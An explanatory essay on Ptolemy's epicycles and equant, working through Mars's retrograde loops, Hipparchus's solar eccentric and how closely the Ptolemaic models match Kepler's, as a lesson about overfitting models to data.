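# Ptolemy's epicycles as a warning about fitting models to data

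## What the planets do, and what epicycles are said to show

Claudius Ptolemy was an astronomer in Alexandria whose main book, the *Almagest*, dates from about AD 150. It gives a method for computing the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the planets on any date, and astronomers relied on it for more than a thousand years. In his scheme the Earth rests in the middle and everything in the sky moves on circles. The best-known part is the epicycle, a small circle that carries a planet and whose centre travels along a larger circle, the deferent.

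Scientists, statisticians and, more recently, people who build AI systems cite epicycles as the standard example of a model that fitted the observations, grew more complicated to keep fitting them, and was wrong all along. Whether Ptolemy's astronomy deserves this reputation depends a good deal on what he had to fit.

### What an observer sees

Anyone who watches a clear sky for a few hours sees it turn. Most stars rise in the east and set in the west, but those near the celestial pole circle it without setting. The stars keep their places relative to one another, while the Sun and Moon move eastward among them. According to the OpenStax textbook chapter *Observing the Sky*, the Sun moves about 1 degree a day, completing the circuit in a year, and the Moon moves about 12 degrees a day.

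Astronomers call the Sun's yearly path the ecliptic. The planets stay close to it, so a planet's longitude, its position along the ecliptic in degrees, locates it fairly well. Ancient planetary models mostly predicted longitude. Measuring their errors takes a smaller unit, the arcminute, which is one sixtieth of a degree. The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

Five planets are easy to see without a telescope: Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. From night to night they usually drift eastward against the stars, as the Sun does. Every so often one of them slows, stops, moves westward for weeks or months, stops again and resumes moving eastward. The westward movement is called retrograde motion.

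According to Beish (2020), in *The 2026-2027 Aphelic Apparition of Mars*, Mars will move backward, or westward, against the stars from 10 January to 1 April 2027. By his coordinates, the two turning points are about 20 degrees apart, or some forty widths of the full Moon. Almost exactly halfway through, on 19 February, Mars comes to opposition, when it stands opposite the Sun in the sky. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backward around every opposition and at no other time.

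Mars also brightens as it approaches opposition, enough to notice with the naked eye. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter object. *Computing Apparent Planetary Magnitudes for The Astronomical Almanac* (2018) gives daily magnitudes for Mars over 62 years, ranging from +1.86 to −2.94, a factor of roughly eighty in brightness. The average is +0.71 over all days and −1.98 at opposition. Nearly all of the change comes from distance, mainly the distance between Mars and the Earth.

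The loops are only roughly regular. Oppositions of Mars come 780 days apart on average, but BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Mars reaches opposition in February 2027* gives dates from December 2022 to March 2029 that are 770, 764 and 765 days apart. The length of the backward arc and the planet's brightness also vary from one opposition to the next. A calendar from Cambridge University Press lists Mars at magnitude −1.2 in February 2027, about a fifth as bright as it will be at its best in August 2050. A model that produces identical loops at equal intervals will therefore match the general pattern but get the dates wrong.

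Babylonian astronomers had found a rule behind the pattern, which Ptolemy inherited through the Greek astronomer Hipparchus. Over a suitable period, the number of years equals the number of retrograde cycles plus the number of trips the planet makes around the ecliptic. Saturn, for example, completes 57 retrograde cycles and 2 trips around the ecliptic in 59 years. The same rule holds for Jupiter and Mars with their own numbers. The motions of these planets are therefore tied to the length of the Sun's year, although on an Earth-centred view they have no obvious connection with the Sun.

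Unlike the other planets, Mercury and Venus never come to opposition, because Mercury stays within about 28 degrees of the Sun and Venus within about 47. They swing from one side of the Sun to the other, and they move backward while passing between it and the Earth.

### Why a resting Earth, and why circles

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. The obvious objection was that if the Earth moved, we would see the stars from different places at different times of year. The nearer stars should then shift against the farther ones, an effect called stellar parallax. Aristotle had already argued in *On the Heavens* that a moving Earth would make the fixed stars change where they rise and set, which they do not. According to *Observing the Sky*, later Greeks looked for parallax and even recruited sharp-eyed soldiers to help. They found none, so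 either the Earth stood still or the stars were implausibly far away.

The stars are so far away that even the nearest has a parallax of less than a sixtieth of an arcminute, and astronomers first measured a star's parallax in the 1830s. UNLV's teaching page *aristotle stellar parallax* rates the missing shift as a strong argument for a resting Earth right up to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. That seems fair, though the Greeks did know how a moving Earth could fit with the missing shift. Omodeo and Tupikova (2016), in *Cosmology and Epistemology*, point out that Aristotle himself reported the Pythagorean reply that, if the universe is big enough, an observer some way off its centre sees the same sky as one at the centre. Ptolemy used a version of this idea when he argued that the Earth is a mere point compared with the sphere of the stars, because the horizon cuts the sky into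 equal halves wherever one stands. Anyone who argued that the Earth moves around the Sun had to claim that its whole orbit was also a mere point by comparison.

The Earth's daily rotation was a separate proposal. In the translation on MacTutor's *Ptolemy's hypotheses of astronomy*, Ptolemy grants that the stars alone might give no reason to reject it. He objects instead that if the Earth turned that fast, clouds and thrown objects would fall behind and always appear to move west. He considers the reply that the air turns with the Earth, but answers that things carried along with the air would then seem to hang still, whereas birds and stones plainly move about. He was wrong because a thrown stone keeps the sideways speed it had before the throw, but nobody in his day had a worked-out theory of motion that predicted this.

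Ancient astronomers had both good and bad reasons for preferring circles. The stars trace circles around the pole each night. Circular motion repeats, as the planets' cycles roughly do, and astronomers could calculate it with the geometry of the day. Ptolemy drew up a table of chords for this, which served the same purpose as a modern sine table. He also held that the heavens consist of aether, a material the same in all its parts, whose natural motion is uniform and circular. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse*, a history of the subject, emphasizes this last kind of reason, the belief that the circle was the perfect curve and the only one fit for a heavenly body.

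### The main dates

The dates for the Greek astronomers follow the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's article *Ptolemy* (2008).

- About 200 BC: Apollonius of Perga applies epicycles to the points where a planet stops and turns. He also proves (unless someone did so earlier) that an epicycle and an off-centre circle, or eccentric, can produce the same motion.
- About 150 to 127 BC: Hipparchus combines Babylonian eclipse records with his own observations and builds a theory of the Sun and Moon good enough to predict eclipses. He shows that the existing theories of the planets fail and offers none of his own.
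- About AD 150: Ptolemy, whose dated observations run from 127 to 141, completes the *Almagest*, with the first satisfactory models of the five planets.
- About 1270: astronomers working for Alfonso X of Castile compile the Alfonsine Tables, which let European astronomers compute planetary positions by Ptolemy's methods.
- 1543: Nicolaus Copernicus publishes *De revolutionibus*, with the Earth as one of the planets moving around the Sun.
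- 1609: Johannes Kepler publishes *Astronomia nova*, in which Mars moves on an ellipse.
- 1687: Isaac Newton publishes the *Principia* and derives the planets' motions from a law of gravitation.

### The warning and its four claims

In the usual story, ancient astronomers were committed to circles, but the planets do not move in circles around the Earth, so the astronomers put circles on circles. Whenever better observations exposed a new error, someone added another circle to remove it. The predictions improved and the model grew, but no one learned why the planets move as they do until Kepler and Newton started afresh and found a simple law. Enough circles can reproduce any path, so the good fit was never evidence that the model was true. The story's moral for anyone who fits models to data is to distrust a good fit that comes from adding more and more parts.

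*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a paper about measuring the abilities of AI models, has nearly all of this in a few lines: an epicycle for each new observation, a better fit each time, a model growing without limit and no law at the end of it. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) tells a friendlier version in which the second and third epicycles are a triumph of calculation. The story contains four separate claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

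- Astronomers kept adding circles.
- The additions made the predictions better.
- The circles explained nothing.
- Nobody tested the mechanisms.

Whether astronomers kept adding circles between Ptolemy and Copernicus can be settled by counting the circles in the tables and treatises they used. *Observing the Sky* says Ptolemy himself used dozens of circles, and *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* mentions a later improvement by means of secondary epicycles, placed on the first ones. The *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* gives some reason for doubt. Ptolemy found two irregularities in each planet's motion, used an epicycle for one, and chose an off-centre circle for the other to avoid a double epicycle. The popular story is also unreliable about who added what. W. W. Norton's *The Motions of Planets in the Sky* credits Ptolemy with an embellishment that let the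 Earth-centred model produce retrograde motion, but epicycles had done that since Apollonius at the latest, more than three centuries earlier.

Sources disagree about how well epicycles predict. A lecture slide from the University of Winnipeg says epicycles have no predictive power because enough of them will fit any orbit. The general method of using as many circles as you like does rule out almost nothing, but a particular model, with a fixed number of circles and fixed sizes and speeds, gives one longitude for Mars on a given date, and observation can prove it wrong. *A primer on Fourier Series* claims instead that the Earth-centred system was more accurate than Aristarchus's Sun-centred one. That comparison is doubtful, because the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* describes Aristarchus's theory as purely descriptive, which leaves no computed positions to compare. A more useful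 test is to run a model with and without one particular change and measure how many degrees or arcminutes of error the change removes.

The claim about testing depends on whether a device has consequences beyond the longitudes that led an astronomer to introduce it. An epicycle changes a planet's distance from the Earth, and distance affects how bright a planet looks and how large the Moon looks. An astronomer could choose to check these effects. A change is ad hoc if it is made only to remove a known mismatch and has no other consequences. Critics tend to assume that all epicycles were ad hoc.

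### Three senses of "explain"

That leaves the claim that the circles explained nothing, which is the hardest to check because people mean different things by it.

People who say that epicycles don't explain the planets' motions sometimes mean that Ptolemy named no physical cause. Gravity is the usual example of what he lacked, although Newton declined to say what caused gravity. The charge has some support. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* says the Greeks gave up the search for causes and settled for describing motions, and the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography* calls the physical theories Ptolemy inherited "mere speculation". Ptolemy considered physics guesswork compared with mathematics, and he thought it pointless to ask why heavy things move toward the centre once astronomy had shown that the Earth was there. Medieval scholars turned this into a division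 of labour in which mathematicians described the facts and philosophers supplied the causes. The mathematicians' task is called "saving the phenomena", which means reproducing the appearances whether or not the model is physically true. Omodeo and Tupikova think it a mistake to read that division back into Ptolemy. They argue that he did have views about the physical world, and that he reasoned from the heavens to earthly physics, whereas Aristotle had reasoned in the opposite direction.

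A different complaint, here called the unifying sense, is that Ptolemy's scheme assumed separately what a better theory would derive from one assumption. *Modeling the History of Astronomy* (2013), which describes classroom simulations of the old systems, lists what a simplified Ptolemaic model leaves unexplained. Retrograde motion falls at opposition only because the modeller sets the speeds to make it do so. The model gives no reason why planets should come in two types, those that reach opposition and those that stay near the Sun. It also doesn't determine the order of the planets outward from the Earth, and Ptolemy admitted in the *Almagest* that his own order was arbitrary. Much of this follows from the single supposition that the Earth moves. Mars appears to move backward when the Earth, on its smaller orbit, overtakes it, and this can happen only when the Earth lies between Mars and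 the Sun, which is opposition.

The remaining sense is independent success, where the model gives right answers about quantities that nobody used to build it. Predicting next year's longitude of Mars with a model fitted to past longitudes is a real test, but only of the quantity the model was fitted to. Getting the planet's distance or brightness right as well would be stronger evidence, because nobody had adjusted the model to match them. Ptolemy appealed to this sort of evidence in a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*. Working outward from the Moon, he obtained a greatest distance for Venus very close to the least distance of the Sun, which he had found separately, from eclipses. He took the match as striking proof that his system was right, but it was a coincidence. His distance for the Sun was too small by a factor of about twenty.

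## The epicycle and the backward motion of the planets

### Hipparchus's Sun

The effect of the circles is easiest to see with the Sun, which never moves backward but moves unevenly. Hipparchus counted 94½ days from the spring equinox to the summer solstice and 92½ days from the solstice to the autumn equinox, which left about 178 days for autumn and winter together. The Sun covers 90 degrees of the ecliptic in each season, so it appears to move more slowly in spring and summer than in autumn and winter.

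Hipparchus had the Sun move at a constant speed around an eccentric, a circle whose centre is some way from the Earth. The Sun then looks slowest at apogee, its farthest point from us, just as a distant aeroplane seems slow.

The season lengths fix the size and direction of the displacement. *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, gives the calculation in modern form. At constant speed the Sun travels 360/365.25, or 0.986, degrees of its circle a day, which makes 93.1 degrees in spring and 91.2 degrees in summer. Someone at the centre of the circle would see those angles, but someone on the Earth sees 90 degrees in each season. Only one position for the Earth makes both seasons span 90 degrees. Hipparchus found that this position is 1/24 of the radius from the centre, with the apogee 24½ degrees before the summer solstice. A modern solution of the same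 equations gives 1/24.17, close to his value.

This displacement changes the Sun's longitude by up to 2.4 degrees either way, compared with a Sun moving evenly around the Earth. According to a figure cited in the same chapter, the largest error left in Hipparchus's longitudes was about 22 arcminutes.

In *The Almagest*, Ptolemy reports that he measured the seasons again nearly three centuries later and found the same lengths, and therefore the same circle. His test wasn't sensitive enough to show that the Sun's apogee had moved about four degrees in the meantime.

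### The same motion from an epicycle

Ptolemy then proves that a small epicycle gives the same motion. On Hipparchus's eccentric, the path from the Earth to the Sun runs 1 unit in a fixed direction to the centre of the circle, and then 24 units in a direction that turns once a year. Taking these two steps in the other order leads to the same point, because the two routes together form a parallelogram. On the second route, the Sun moves on an epicycle of radius 1, whose centre moves around the Earth on a deferent of radius 24. The line from the epicycle's centre to the Sun has to keep a fixed direction, so the Sun must turn on the epicycle at the same rate as the deferent turns, but in the opposite direction.

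The eccentric and the epicycle put the Sun in the same place at every moment, so no observation of its direction or distance can distinguish them. Ptolemy chose the eccentric because it was simpler, needing "one and not two movements". He also showed that a larger or smaller eccentric with the same proportions puts the Sun in the same direction. The longitudes therefore fix the ratio of the eccentricity to the circle's radius, 1 to 24, but not the size of the circle.

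### Making a planet go backward

An epicycle can do something that an eccentric like the Sun's cannot, provided that the planet turns on it in the same sense as the deferent. The construction goes like this:

1. Draw a large circle around the Earth, the deferent, and let a point C move eastward along it at a constant speed. C takes as long to go round as the planet takes, on average, to go round the ecliptic.
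2. Draw a smaller circle around C, the epicycle, which travels along with C.
3. Put the planet on the epicycle and let it turn at a constant speed, in the same sense as C.

When the planet is on the outer side of the epicycle, its motion around the epicycle's center adds to the center's own motion, and the planet moves quickly eastward. On the inner side, which faces the Earth, the planet's motion around the center is westward and opposes the center's motion. If the westward motion is faster, an observer on the Earth sees the planet go backward.

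For Mars, Ptolemy used a deferent of radius 60 and an epicycle of radius 39.5, though only the ratio of the two matters. The epicycle's centre, C, goes round the deferent in 687 days, or 0.524 degrees a day. The line from C to the planet turns once a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. Ptolemy's full model also moves the Earth off the centre of the deferent, which the bare epicycle leaves out.

The sideways speed of a point on a circle is proportional to the radius times the rate of turning, and dividing by the distance of the observer gives the apparent rate in degrees a day. At opposition Mars is on the inner side, at a distance of 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units, so its apparent rate is

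(60 × 0.524 − 39.5 × 0.986) / 20.5 = (31.4 − 38.9) / 20.5 = −0.37 degrees a day.

The minus sign means that Mars moves westward. On the outer side of the epicycle, the two speeds add and the distance is 99.5 units, so Mars moves eastward at 0.71 degrees a day. If the epicycle's radius were below about 32 units, Mars would slow down at opposition but never turn back.

Apollonius found a geometrical rule for where the planet appears to stop. It stops at the point where a line from the Earth enters the epicycle if half the length of the line inside the epicycle, divided by the length from the Earth to that point, equals the speed of C divided by the planet's speed on the epicycle. This last speed is measured relative to the line joining C to the Earth, so for Mars it is 0.986 − 0.524 = 0.462 degrees a day. The rule then gives a backward movement of about 16 degrees in 73 days.

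By Beish's dates, Mars will move backward about 20 degrees in 81 days in early 2027, an average of 0.25 degrees a day. The model's average is 0.22, which is good agreement for two circles and two constant speeds. At opposition, the model's rate is 0.37 degrees a day, about 1.6 times its average for the loop. If the same ratio holds in the sky, Mars will be moving backward at about 0.4 degrees a day at opposition on 19 February 2027.

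Without the epicycle, Mars would be at C, always moving steadily eastward. Seen from the Earth, the planet on its epicycle can be as much as 41 degrees from C, so the deferent alone would be wrong by up to that much twice in every cycle of loops. For Jupiter, whose epicycle has a radius of 11.5, the maximum error is 11 degrees.

### Brightness and distance

Mars can move backward only on the inner side of the epicycle, where it is nearest to the Earth. The epicycle that produces the loops therefore also makes Mars brightest in the middle of them, as observed. With Mars's periods, an epicycle turning the other way would never carry the planet backward, so an astronomer could not choose a direction of rotation that produced the loops but got the brightness wrong.

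The model also gets the amount of brightening about right. Its farthest and nearest distances for Mars, 99.5 and 20.5, differ by a factor of 4.9. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so Mars should be about 24 times as bright at its nearest as at its farthest. In the 62 years of magnitudes described earlier, the average at opposition is about 34 times as bright as the faintest value. The Greeks could not have made this comparison, since they judged brightness by eye. Nobody knows whether the brightening of Mars was part of the reason for adopting epicycles. If it was, predicting the general pattern would count for less, but the predicted amount would still count, because it comes from a ratio that Ptolemy set using longitudes.

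Two other devices show that it could have gone differently. In the fourth century BC Eudoxus produced backward motion with nested spheres, all centred on the Earth. Those spheres keep a planet at a fixed distance, so they don't explain why it would brighten. The other device is part of the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator recovered from a shipwreck of about 60 BC, which Evans and Carman describe in *Mechanical Astronomy*. A pin on one gear slides in a slot on a second gear, whose axis is slightly offset from the first's. When the first gear turns steadily, the second speeds up and slows down.

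The surviving pin and slot drove the Moon's pointer. The same arrangement, mounted on the gear that carries the Sun, can turn a pointer for Mars backward at the proper times. It gives exactly the same angles as an epicycle, but with no change of distance. Ptolemy complained that model-makers' devices showed "the phenomenon only", and Evans and Carman suspect that he had mechanisms like this in mind. Someone who wanted only longitudes would have had no reason to prefer the epicycle.

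*The Ptolemaic universe* calls Ptolemy's finished theory ad hoc because it "explains only those phenomena built into the model". That seems too harsh for the epicycle of Mars, which was built to produce the planet's backward loops but also makes Mars brighten during them. Whether the epicycle explains the motion is a separate question.

### The line that follows the Sun

The model contains a regularity that nothing in it explains. The line from C to Mars is always parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves evenly at the real one's average speed. The same is true of Jupiter and Saturn, so the three lines always point the same way, even though C takes less than two years to go round the deferent for Mars, nearly twelve for Jupiter and more than twenty-nine for Saturn.

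This is the Babylonian rule from the previous section in geometrical form. In 79 years, Mars makes 42 trips around the ecliptic and 37 loops. The trips give the speed of C, and the loops give the speed of the planet on its epicycle, measured from the line between C and the Earth. Since 42 + 37 = 79, the two speeds add up to one turn a year, the same as the Sun's. The loops must also be centred on opposition, so the line from C to the planet must point toward the Earth exactly when the Sun is on the other side of the Earth. At that moment it points in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun, and because both lines turn at the same rate, they stay parallel.

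Anyone who fits an epicycle to the observations has to make the lines parallel, but the observations don't show why the Sun should regulate three planets that have no other connection with it. Mercury and Venus also follow the Sun, but for them C stays in line with the mean Sun while the planet circles C at its own rate. Ptolemy put all this into his models as a rule, but it has a single cause, the Earth's yearly motion, which comes up again with Copernicus.

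### Did epicycles begin with a moving Earth?

Scholz (2022), in *From heliocentrism to epicycles*, thinks the parallel lines are left over from the epicycle's origin in a Sun-centred model. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, using ancient geometry to work out how Mars moves as seen from the Earth leads to a deferent and an epicycle, with the parallel lines already in place. Apollonius was proving theorems about epicycles at most a generation or so after Aristarchus proposed a moving Earth. Scholz doubts that this is a coincidence, or that a geometer as good as Apollonius missed the connection.

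He also argues that astronomers at the time could have used the Sun-centred idea for calculation. From a single loop of Mars in 2022, using a square's diagonal instead of trigonometry, he gets an epicycle of 42 units, compared with Ptolemy's 39.5. This answers the historian Otto Neugebauer's claim that without a large stock of data the Sun-centred idea was "only a useless play on words". Neugebauer also thought it unlikely that Aristarchus had a theory of the planets, because the sources mention none. Scholz calls this argument circular, and it is at least weak, since Aristarchus's treatise on the subject is lost.

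But the lack of evidence also weakens Scholz's case. He concedes that the direct evidence is sparse, and no surviving text connects epicycles with a moving Earth. Intellectual Mathematics' *Notes on “the difference between Pre-Copernican and Copernican heliocentrism”* summarises an argument by Carman, who co-wrote *Mechanical Astronomy*, that Aristarchus had only the Earth move around the Sun. If so, his hypothesis said nothing about planetary loops and could not have led to epicycles for them. The notes reject this argument because Aristarchus knew that the missing parallax counted against his hypothesis, and it is hard to see why he would have asserted a moving Earth if it had only disadvantages. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about the contents of a lost book.

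Another difficulty with reading the parallel lines as a trace is that anyone who fitted an epicycle to the Babylonian periods would have arrived at them, whatever he believed about the Earth. The lines are therefore consistent with Scholz's account but do not favour it over others.

Evans and Carman suggest another possible origin for the epicycle. Gears existed by about the middle of the third century BC, probably before epicycles, and a gear riding on another gear could have suggested a circle riding on a circle. Or the epicycle may have begun as an attempt to reproduce Babylonian predictions geometrically. They present this as a possibility and admit that much of it is speculation. A letter in the journal Inference objects that the design of the Antikythera mechanism belongs with the epicycle theory of Hipparchus's time and later, so the machine would be based on the theory. Evans and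 Carman allow that the surviving machine may be late, but their case doesn't depend on its date.

According to Evans and Carman, later work has thoroughly refuted historians' earlier claim that Heraclides of Pontus, in the fourth century BC, made Mercury and Venus circle the Sun. That theory would have been a halfway stage towards the epicycle. They think an epicycle centred on the Sun's direction is such an obvious way to keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun that several people may have thought of it independently. On present evidence, the origin of the epicycle is unknown.

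### Equal loops

The simple epicycle, with the Earth at the centre of the deferent and both speeds constant, wrongly makes every loop identical. In this model, Mars always goes back 16 degrees in 73 days, and each loop comes 780 days after the last and 49 degrees farther along the ecliptic.

Mars's real loops differ in size and spacing. The 2027 loop is about four degrees longer than the model's. The gaps between the four oppositions from December 2022 to March 2029 are 10 to 16 days shorter than the 780-day average. These oppositions are only 34 to 40 degrees apart on the ecliptic. If the model matched the first opposition, it would put the last about 41 days too late. Longer gaps in other years restore the average, so the error keeps growing and shrinking.

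According to Ptolemy, other astronomers had worked with a single irregularity and an arc of backward motion of fixed length, but Hipparchus insisted that each planet has two irregularities and arcs of varying length. One irregularity depends on the planet's position on the ecliptic and the other on its position relative to the Sun. People had tried eccentrics, epicycles and combinations of both, and had computed long-running tables from them. Ptolemy judged that some of these attempts failed completely and others succeeded only in part.

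Nearly three centuries before the *Almagest*, Hipparchus arranged the available observations in a more useful form and showed that they disagreed with the epicycle models of his day. The natural repair was to move the deferent off centre, as he had done with the Sun's circle. This helps, but as Scholz points out, one displacement cannot account for both the uneven spacing of the loops and their uneven lengths.

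## The equant and the uneven motion of Mars

The equant is the clearest case in the *Almagest* of a change made to fit the data. It is a point to one side of the deferent's centre, from which the epicycle's centre appears to move uniformly. It had no basis in the physics of the time, but Ptolemy adopted it because simpler models got Mars's loops wrong.

### Spacing and width

Mars's loops are farther apart in one half of the ecliptic than in the other, so C appears from the Earth to move faster there. An eccentric deferent produces this effect, as it did in Hipparchus's model of the Sun. If the deferent has a radius of 60 units, the Earth must be about 12 units from its centre to match the spacing. C is then about 72 units from the Earth at apogee and 48 at perigee, its nearest point.

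A loop looks wider when the epicycle is nearer, and also when C moves more slowly, because C's eastward motion then cancels less of the planet's westward motion. Mars's loops are widest, at about 20 degrees, near apogee, where C is slow but far away, and shrink to about 10 degrees near perigee. To match this, the change in speed has to outweigh the change in distance, but it doesn't when the Earth is 12 units off centre.

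The table compares the real planet with four models, all of which use Ptolemy's epicycle of 39.5 units. The speed in the last row is Mars's speed around the Sun, which C's motion represents in the models.

| Model | C's speed at apogee / perigee (degrees a day) | Width of loop at apogee / perigee (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth at the centre | 0.52 / 0.52 | 16 / 16 |
| Earth 6 units off centre, no equant | 0.48 / 0.58 | 13 / 21 |
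| Earth 12 units off centre, no equant | 0.44 / 0.66 | 11 / 32 |
| Earth 6 units off centre, equant at 12 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 20 / 11 |
| Mars | 0.44 / 0.63 | about 20 / about 10 |

Without an equant, displacing the Earth by 12 units gets the speeds nearly right but puts the widest loops where Mars makes its narrowest. Displacing it by 6 units still puts the widest loops in the wrong place, and also makes the speeds too even. Matching the widths alone would require moving the Earth about 5 units in the opposite direction. Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, also used Mars's backward arcs to show that the model needs an equant.

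Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 5* (2024), a post on a mathematics blog, compares the problem to a round lawn with trees along its edge. Someone standing off centre sees the nearer trees as larger and more widely spaced. If the gaps imply a greater distance from the centre than the sizes do, the gardener must have spaced the trees unevenly. They may still look evenly spaced from another spot on the lawn, which corresponds to the equant.

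### Ptolemy's model

Ptolemy put the deferent's centre 6 units from the Earth to fit the widths, and the equant 12 units from the Earth in the same direction to fit the speeds. C stays 60 units from the deferent's centre, so its distance from the Earth varies between 54 and 66 units. The line from the equant to C turns at a steady 0.524 degrees a day.

C therefore travels fastest when it is farthest from the equant. At apogee it is 54 units from the equant and 66 from the Earth, so from the Earth it appears to move 0.524 × 54/66 = 0.43 degrees a day. At perigee the two distances are swapped, so it appears to move 0.524 × 66/54 = 0.64 degrees a day.

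The equant added no adjustable number to Ptolemy's model of Mars. A plain eccentric has two quantities to fit, the Earth's distance from the deferent's centre and the direction of the apogee. Ptolemy's model has the same two, because he put the deferent's centre halfway between the Earth and the equant. He used the same rule for Venus, Jupiter and Saturn, with a different distance for each.

### Three oppositions

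Ptolemy found the 12 units using oppositions of Mars to the mean Sun. The Earth, Mars and C are then in line, so Mars has the same longitude as C and the epicycle can be ignored.

His three oppositions of Mars date from December 130, February 135 and May 139, at longitudes of 81°, 148°50′ and 242°34′. Not counting complete circuits, C moved 67°50′ in the first interval and 93°44′ in the second, as seen from the Earth. At its average speed it would have moved 81°44′ and 95°28′, so the line from the equant to C must have turned through these angles. The two pairs of angles fix two unknowns, the equant's distance from the Earth and the direction of the line joining them.

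Ptolemy first calculated the equant's distance from Earth as if C moved on a circle centred on the equant, and got about 13 units. But C moves on the deferent, whose centre is half as far from Earth. He corrected the angles for the difference between the two circles, solved the problem again, and repeated this until the distance settled at 12. He calculated the epicycle's radius from one more observation, made when Mars was away from opposition.

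The finished model reproduces both intervals to within an arcminute, but this is no evidence for it, since two unknowns can be chosen to match two intervals. The observations are also in some doubt. According to *Claims of Originality and Innovation in Ptolemy's Almagest*, many of those in the *Almagest* look altered or even invented to fit theories Ptolemy already held, perhaps to give his readers a tidier derivation. A fair test of the model has to use other positions of Mars.

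The oppositions also barely constrain where the deferent's centre lies. Ptolemy justified the halfway point by claiming that the eccentricity found from C's uneven motion is roughly double the one found from the size of the "retrogradations". The table above shows that this fails if he meant the widths of the loops, and *Claims of Originality and Innovation in Ptolemy's Almagest* makes the same objection. It adds that Mars's daily speeds at opposition, near apogee and near perigee, do give an eccentricity about half the one found from C's motion. The historian Noel Swerdlow thinks that Ptolemy found the halfway point by trial and error, after a plain eccentric had failed on Mars's arcs.

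### How much the predictions improved

Without an eccentric or an equant, the model's direction for C is wrong by up to 11 degrees. At opposition Mars is about a third as far from the Earth as C is, so an error in C's position looks about three times as large in Mars's position. Tony Freeth and Alexander Jones, who reconstructed the Antikythera mechanism, put the worst error for Mars at nearly 38 degrees, which mlehaptics' *The Mars 38° gap* discusses.

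An eccentric deferent removes most of the error at opposition. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022) report in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* that it still leaves errors of several degrees near apogee and perigee, which the equant removes. Based on the widths in the table, a plain eccentric of 12 units would misplace the ends of a loop by about 4 degrees at apogee and 10 at perigee.

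According to *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, an equant gives longitudes within 10 arcminutes of modern theory, even for Mars. This figure holds for the direction of C, or of Mars as seen from the Sun. Near opposition, the error as seen from the Earth can grow to about half a degree.

The tables astronomers actually used did much worse. *The Great Martian Catastrophe and how Tycho (Re-)fixed it* (Carman, 2022) examines the tables in use around 1600, the Alfonsine Tables and the Prutenic Tables, which followed Copernicus. Both usually misplaced Mars by about 2 degrees and occasionally by 5. Earlier historians had blamed most of the 5-degree error on the treatment of the Earth's orbit. Carman attributes only half a degree to that treatment, another half to the lack of Kepler's ellipse and law of speed, and about 4 degrees to a wrong direction for Mars's apogee. On this account, most of the error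 came from one wrong parameter, which adding circles would not have fixed. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe and his assistant Longomontanus had corrected it before Kepler joined them.

### Why it worked

Mars really moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci, which lie on the long axis at equal distances from the centre. Mars's speed varies so that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If half the long axis is 60 units, each focus is about 5.6 units from the centre. In Ptolemy's model, the Earth takes the Sun's place, 6 units from the centre, and the equant is very nearly at the empty focus. The ellipse is almost a circle, only about a quarter of a unit narrower than the deferent on each side.

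Ptolemy's model also agrees closely with Kepler's equal-area law on speed. Under that law, a planet's speeds at its nearest and farthest points are inversely proportional to its distances there. In Ptolemy's model, C's speeds at apogee and perigee are in the ratio 54 to 66 and its distances from the Earth 66 to 54, as the law requires. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 4* (2024) compares the two laws between those points. A quarter of the way round from the farthest point, for example, Mars moves at 194.8 degrees a year by the equant and 193.2 by equal areas, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

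Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, expresses the agreement as a series. Let *e* be the eccentricity of the ellipse (the distance from centre to focus divided by half the long axis), Ω the average angular speed, and θ the angle from the farthest point. Let *a* and *b* be the distances from the Earth to the deferent's centre and from there to the equant, as fractions of the radius. Then, for small *e*:

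- Kepler's angular speed is Ω(1 − 2*e* cos θ + smaller terms).
- The equant's angular speed is Ω(1 − (*a* + *b*) cos θ + smaller terms).

The main terms match if *a* + *b* = 2*e*. Ptolemy's value of *a* + *b* for Mars is 0.2, and 2*e* is about 0.19. The next terms, in *e*², match only if *a*² − *b*² = *e*². Together, the two conditions give *a* = 5*e*/4 and *b* = 3*e*/4, a ratio of 5 to 3. Ptolemy made the two distances equal, so his *e*² terms don't match. Rushkin suggests that the 5 to 3 ratio might have delayed the model's rejection.

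That improvement would make the distances less accurate. Rushkin compares only directions, but the loops also depend on distances. The centre of the real orbit is *e* from the Sun, so moving it out to 5*e*/4 would bring C about 1.4 units too close at perigee. Mars is then only about 14 or 15 units from the Earth at opposition, so its distance would be wrong by about a tenth. Kepler met this conflict between directions and distances when he reused the equant.

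The epicycle needed no such treatment because it represents the Earth's orbit, which is much closer to a circle. Mercury is the exception among the planets because its epicycle represents a markedly elongated orbit, and Ptolemy's model of Mercury is his worst.

### Does success need true parts?

Díez and colleagues use Mars to test selective realism, a position in the philosophy of science. Realists argue that if a theory predicts things it was not built to fit, it would be a miracle for the theory to be wholly false. Since many successful theories have turned out to be false, selective realists claim only that the parts responsible for the predictions were approximately true, and they expect later theories to keep those parts.

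They start with Kepler's model and turn it into Ptolemy's:

1. Replace equal areas for Mars with steady turning about the empty focus.
2. Replace Mars's ellipse with a circle.
3. Make both changes to the Earth's orbit.
4. Hold the Earth still and let the Sun move, carrying Mars's orbit with it.
5. Regroup the same motions into a deferent and an epicycle.
6. Merge the epicycle's centre with its point of uniform motion, and adjust the deferent to suit.

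Steps 4 and 5 don't change the predicted longitudes, and the other steps change them only a little. The conversion therefore explains both Ptolemy's success and the size of his errors.

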